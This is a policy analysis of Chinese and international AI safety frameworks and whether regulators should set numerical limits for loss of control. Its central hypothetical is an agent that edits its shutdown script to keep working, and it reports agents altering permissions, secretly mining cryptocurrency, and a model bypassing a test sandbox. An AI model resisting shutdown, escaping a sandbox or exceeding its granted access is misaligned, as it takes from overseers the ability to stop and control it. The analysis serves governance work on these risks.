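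The testing bodies may also be focusing on qualities other than human control. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting partners for a new benchmark to test generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None of these is about whether people can stop the system, though one of the 31 specific risks the benchmark will cover could concern control, perhaps under value alignment. If shared tests develop around other qualities, drafters of later standards will be able to reuse pass rates for those qualities but will have none for control.

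The wider gap is in what the rules cover. The grading draft applies to applications, the mandatory agent standard to products for the public, and the November notice to devices on sale. None of them covers a model that escapes from its developer's servers. A general AI law could, and the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to the policy analysis *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Until such a law exists, the easiest change would be to extend the agent standard to agents that a company runs or tests internally, which its drafters could do before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

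## What naming a risk without a number achieves

A developer that catches its model resisting shutdown has to decide what to do without a numerical threshold. The texts it can consult either name the danger without setting a value for it or leave every criterion to the developer. A hypothetical case shows how much guidance these texts give.

### Three refusals in 200 runs

An imaginary company is about to release an AI agent that maintains servers. Its engineers run the agent 200 times and order it to shut down halfway through each run. It stops in 197 runs. In the other three it edits the shutdown script and keeps working, so the observed refusal rate is 1.5 per cent.

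Three refusals are too few to estimate precisely how often the agent would refuse commands in the long run under the same conditions. The rates reasonably consistent with the result (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval) run from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent, or from one command in 320 to one in 23.

If a company found its agent disabling shutdown scripts, staff who consulted TC260's Framework 3.0 would recognise the behaviour. The framework describes models that do this and warns that they could evade human intervention and misuse system permissions. But the company could ignore the framework's advice on monitoring and emergency response and release the agent the next day.

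If the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it has to judge the result by its own risk criteria and keep a record. If those criteria forbid any refusal to shut down, it must treat the risk, perhaps by moving the shutdown control to a machine the agent cannot reach. If they cover only outages, three refusals that interrupted nobody's service may need no treatment.

The European code goes further by requiring a signatory to assess loss of control and compare the result with a limit it chose beforehand. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the signatory must also justify the limit and apply safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that may fail. A signatory with a limit of 2 per cent therefore could not rely on a measured rate of 1.5 per cent alone, because the true rate might be over 4 per cent. It would have to test more,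 strengthen its safeguards or hold back the release.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the agent fits none of the loss-of-control tiers well. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow scenarios that prompt it to, and nobody prompted this agent. A Tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection, and the engineers caught this one. OpenAI decides such cases by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If it accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Two careful reviewers could follow this procedure and disagree about the release.

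### A limit of 1 per cent

A shared limit of 1 per cent would not settle the argument either. The observed rate exceeds the limit, which still lies well inside the interval. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, 200 runs would still produce three or more refusals about one time in three. The engineers would need roughly ten times as many runs to show that the rate was above the limit. With 30 refusals in 2,000 runs, the rate would still be 1.5 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 1.0 to 2.1 per cent, with its lower end just above the limit.

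A regulator could avoid the problem by putting the limit on the test result instead of the true rate, so that an agent fails if it refuses three or more commands in 200. Two inspectors with the same log would then have to reach the same verdict. The verdict would sometimes be wrong about the agent, as the probabilities show:

| True refusal rate | Chance of failing the test |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
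| 1% | 32% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 94% |

The rule would also have to limit repeat attempts. An agent that refuses 3 per cent of commands has about a 6 per cent chance of passing, so a developer who ran the test ten times would have a nearly even chance of at least one pass. A usable number therefore needs a test procedure, and writing that procedure takes more work than choosing the number.

### The risk on the agenda

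Naming a risk can get officials to work on it even without a number. Xi Jinping's remark in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control is the clearest sign that the subject has reached the top of the Chinese state. The Straits Times reports that in the same speech he asked the authorities to watch both intrinsic and derivative risks, which are two of TC260's risk categories.

That does not show that the frameworks put the subject there. Version 3.0, which echoes his words, came out two months after the speech, so TC260 may have been following Xi. An official who had never read version 1.0 would also have had reason to worry because of recent incidents. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a report from the conference where Xi spoke, describes agents that changed system permissions at night, diverted servers to mine cryptocurrency without telling the engineers, and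 emptied a safety manager's mailbox.

The evidence is better for drafters and researchers, who have taken up the problem in their own work. TC260 is writing the mandatory standard for agents. At the Shanghai conference, Zhu Xufeng, a dean at Tsinghua University, presented another framework for agent safety, with four layers of threat ranging from false knowledge to physical damage. Concordia AI reported on its monitoring of 47 frontier models and warned that AI was compressing research cycles from years to days, which leaves people less time to review the results. None of this work depended on a threshold. But Zhu counted more than 60 AI governance frameworks worldwide, and with that many, another description of the danger adds less than the first did.

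### A ground for regulators

A regulator who wanted an explanation from the hypothetical company could cite version 3.0 of the framework, and the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem. Law professor Wen Yuheng said in an interview published by 杭州网 that companies that voluntarily adopt the framework's recommendations will earn more trust from consumers. A company therefore has some reason to answer the regulator, even though it has no duty to.

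It is less clear how much the regulator could check. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a broadcaster's report on the release, quotes Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre, who said that compliance testing still had gaps and called for regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Such a system could include a shutdown test. Until someone supplies one, inspectors can ask whether a company looked for resistance to shutdown, but they have no agreed way to judge what it found.

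### A signal abroad

On 15 September 2026, reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about warnings from American AI researchers, one of whom had put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role.

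The framework gave Guo something to show shortly before a summit between Xi and Donald Trump, but it committed China to very little. In the same week a state newspaper, Global Times, attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a Cold War tactic, according to The Straits Times. Naming a danger without setting a limit lets a government say it takes the risk seriously while rejecting a slowdown, and other governments cannot tell from the text how much development it would give up. A number would commit China to more and so make its stated concern more believable.

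OhmyNews notes that version 3.0 also includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides among its principles for trustworthy AI. A foreign reader may take the passage on runaway AI as common ground and these principles as a complaint about American policy. The same commentary says technical talks between the two countries have reached the design of safety indicators and verification procedures. If that is right, negotiators need the numbers the framework leaves out, because they cannot verify compliance with a warning alone.

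### What a name cannot settle

Real company policies have the same weakness as the invented case, in which two reviewers reached opposite conclusions from one log. Google DeepMind has a warning level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when its developers cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the policy, calls this wording notably vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would decide the matter. If a model refused three times in 200 runs, one assessor could argue that this risk cannot be ruled out, while another could argue that the 197 obedient runs show control is largely intact.

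Naming a risk also cannot trigger a halt. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards and responses apply to a system. They argue that tiers make companies plan their responses and show the public how much risk society is accepting. TC260's five grades are also categories, but the published accounts don't attach a fixed response to any of them, so an official who learned that an agent was in the top grade would still have to decide how to respond.

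Without a limit, nobody can show that a company crossed one. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at the British AI Security Institute. Version 3.0 of the framework, published a month later, describes models that break out of test environments. The incident matches that description, but a reader cannot say whether Moonshot broke a rule, because the framework sets no limit on how often, or how far, a model may escape.

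### Have Chinese developers changed their conduct?

In a late 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute found published safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. TC260 had released version 1.0 of its framework a year earlier and version 2.0 a few months earlier, but neither had yet prompted these three companies to publish their own.

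A year later two of the three had published something. Z.AI staff helped write the open-weight framework of November 2026. In December DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out its three levels:

| Level | Capability | Condition for publishing the weights |
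|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | None beyond ordinary checks |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval, and tests without guardrails |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record |

DeepSeek approves downloads separately from access through its own website because nobody can recall a model's weights (the files that hold the trained model) once they are published. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company compares models area by area, since a model with a mediocre overall ranking may still be dangerous at one task. It tests download candidates without its online service's protections because copies run by others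 will not have them. If a top-level model lacks a safety margin, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it with another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

This is much closer to a complete limit than anything TC260 has published. It ties a fixed consequence to a level, and it sets the level by comparison with other models instead of by a number. An unchanged model could therefore drop from L3 to L1 within a year because rivals had overtaken it. That makes some sense for cyberattacks, since an attacker would download the stronger rival. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a better model elsewhere does nothing to stop DeepSeek's model from copying itself to other machines.

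How DeepSeek will judge a safety margin is also unclear. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the company wrote that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek has not withheld any model under the policy.

There is little evidence of testing. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released over several years. The count cannot show a trend, because it mixes models from before and after the frameworks and a company may test without publishing. Safety tests also need not include any on loss of control. Actualno adds that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced abilities for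 offensive cyber operations, but this concerns misuse by attackers, not escape from control. No Chinese developer is known to have delayed a release because its model resisted shutdown.

Publishing a policy is only a first step in any country. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company policies against a common list of criteria. It calculated that an imaginary company adopting the best existing commitment on each criterion would score only 54 per cent. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that would contain a threshold, that company would score 39 per cent, and the median real company scored 17 per cent. The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

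### Other causes of DeepSeek's policy

Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct consequence of the shift marked by version 3.0, which came out less than three months earlier. It offers little evidence apart from the timing, and the policy's content suggests that DeepSeek followed the European code instead. Its four risks are those of the code, apart from radiological and nuclear weapons, and it uses the European term "systemic risk". It leaves out the items that set TC260's list apart, such as ideological security and foreign export controls, and has three levels of its own instead of TC260's five grades.

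The timing also fits European influence. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the European Commission could not request information, demand access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. DeepSeek published its policy four months later as a summary, which is also what the code asks signatories to publish. Growing capabilities are a third possible cause. By 2026 Chinese models could do more harm than those of 2024, and Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox in public view.

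Several of these causes probably worked together. A policy from a Chinese developer with no European users, or one built on TC260's grades, would be better evidence of a domestic effect. The frameworks have plausibly influenced how Chinese companies describe loss of control, but there is no good evidence yet that they have changed what a company releases.

### The case for waiting

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is the classic analysis of this choice. In law a "standard" is an open requirement, unlike the technical standards of SC 42. A rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard against driving at an excessive speed leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to work out the right content before any case arises, but standards take more work to apply,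 because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work it out each time. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when similar cases come up often.

Suppose a regulator needs 100 units of effort to work out a sound limit on refusals, and 5 extra units to judge each case without one. Setting the limit saves effort only after 20 cases. Five developers that each release one frontier model a year would take four years to produce 20 cases, and by then the limit might be out of date. On this reasoning, a requirement without a number suits frontier models, while a numerical limit suits ordinary agent products, which come out in large numbers.

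Early numbers can also be badly chosen. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's policy of August 2025 set a numerical threshold for loss of control that required the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The institute found that the threshold was not tied to any threat scenario or safeguard. The invented agent could easily meet it, because MASK does not test whether a model obeys a shutdown command. A developer can also train a model to pass a known test. A limit can become a safe harbour, protecting companies that stay within it from legal action. With a limit of 1 per cent, a developer whose agent refuses 0.9 per cent of commands has little reason to investigate the refusals.

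In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish risk thresholds, which limit risk (for example, the yearly probability of a disaster), from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

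The invented agent shows why these estimates are so hard to make. Suppose it receives 1,000 shutdown commands a year and refuses 15. If one refusal in 1,000 grew into an escape that staff could not contain, there would be one such escape in about 67 years. If it were one in a million, there would be one in about 67,000 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the same test result supports estimates a thousand times apart. *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) gives a similar reason for caution, describing defences for AI as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult.

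Naming a risk without setting a number lets a regulator respond to cases nobody foresaw. A limit on the number of refused shutdown commands would miss an agent that obeyed every command but had already started a copy of itself elsewhere. Under the principle that AI must remain under human control, a regulator could act against that agent as well as one that refused to shut down.

### When discretion excuses inaction

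The official could also do nothing. In one paragraph of version 3.0, TC260 asks for both an inclusive attitude to AI development, with room for error, and timely measures against risks to human survival. Faced with three refusals in 200 runs, an official could cite the beginning of the paragraph to let the agent through or the end to delay it, without misreading either part. The company could not predict the decision, and the public could not tell afterwards whether the official had been flexible or negligent.

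Kaplow's argument also depends on a later decision still being useful. A court can decide what "excessive speed" means after a crash, and the prospect of a penalty makes other drivers slow down. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no court able to impose a penalty. Open requirements are therefore weakest against the most severe harm, so the small number of frontier releases is a weaker argument against a rule than it first appears.

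A wrong number is also less dangerous in a text that is easy to revise. TC260 issues a new framework every year, so it could publish a provisional limit one September and correct it the next. It could also test a limit in the regulatory sandboxes that Version 3.0 recommends, which are controlled trials under official supervision. According to OhmyNews, these come with entry criteria for each field and conditions for exemption from liability. Companies in a sandbox could report every time a model refused a shutdown command without fear of punishment, and regulators would learn what rates are normal before setting a limit for everyone.

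Some Chinese researchers already want thresholds combined with other protections. Weng's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), a Central Party School paper that compares an AI accident to the Chernobyl disaster, proposes safety thresholds together with worst-case planning and redundant safeguards. This combination addresses part of the argument for waiting to set thresholds, since an independent backup still protects people if the threshold is too loose.

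A first number could also determine when a company must do more testing, rather than whether it may release its model. For example, every developer could be required to run a standard shutdown test, and a single confirmed refusal to shut down would oblige it to inform the regulator and repeat the test with 2,000 runs before release. This rule would specify the hazard, the indicator, the value and the action, and setting the value at one refusal would not require agreement on how much risk society should accept. If the rule proved too strict, developers would spend some extra days testing. If it proved too loose, the regulator would at least have a record of refusals to help it choose a better number.
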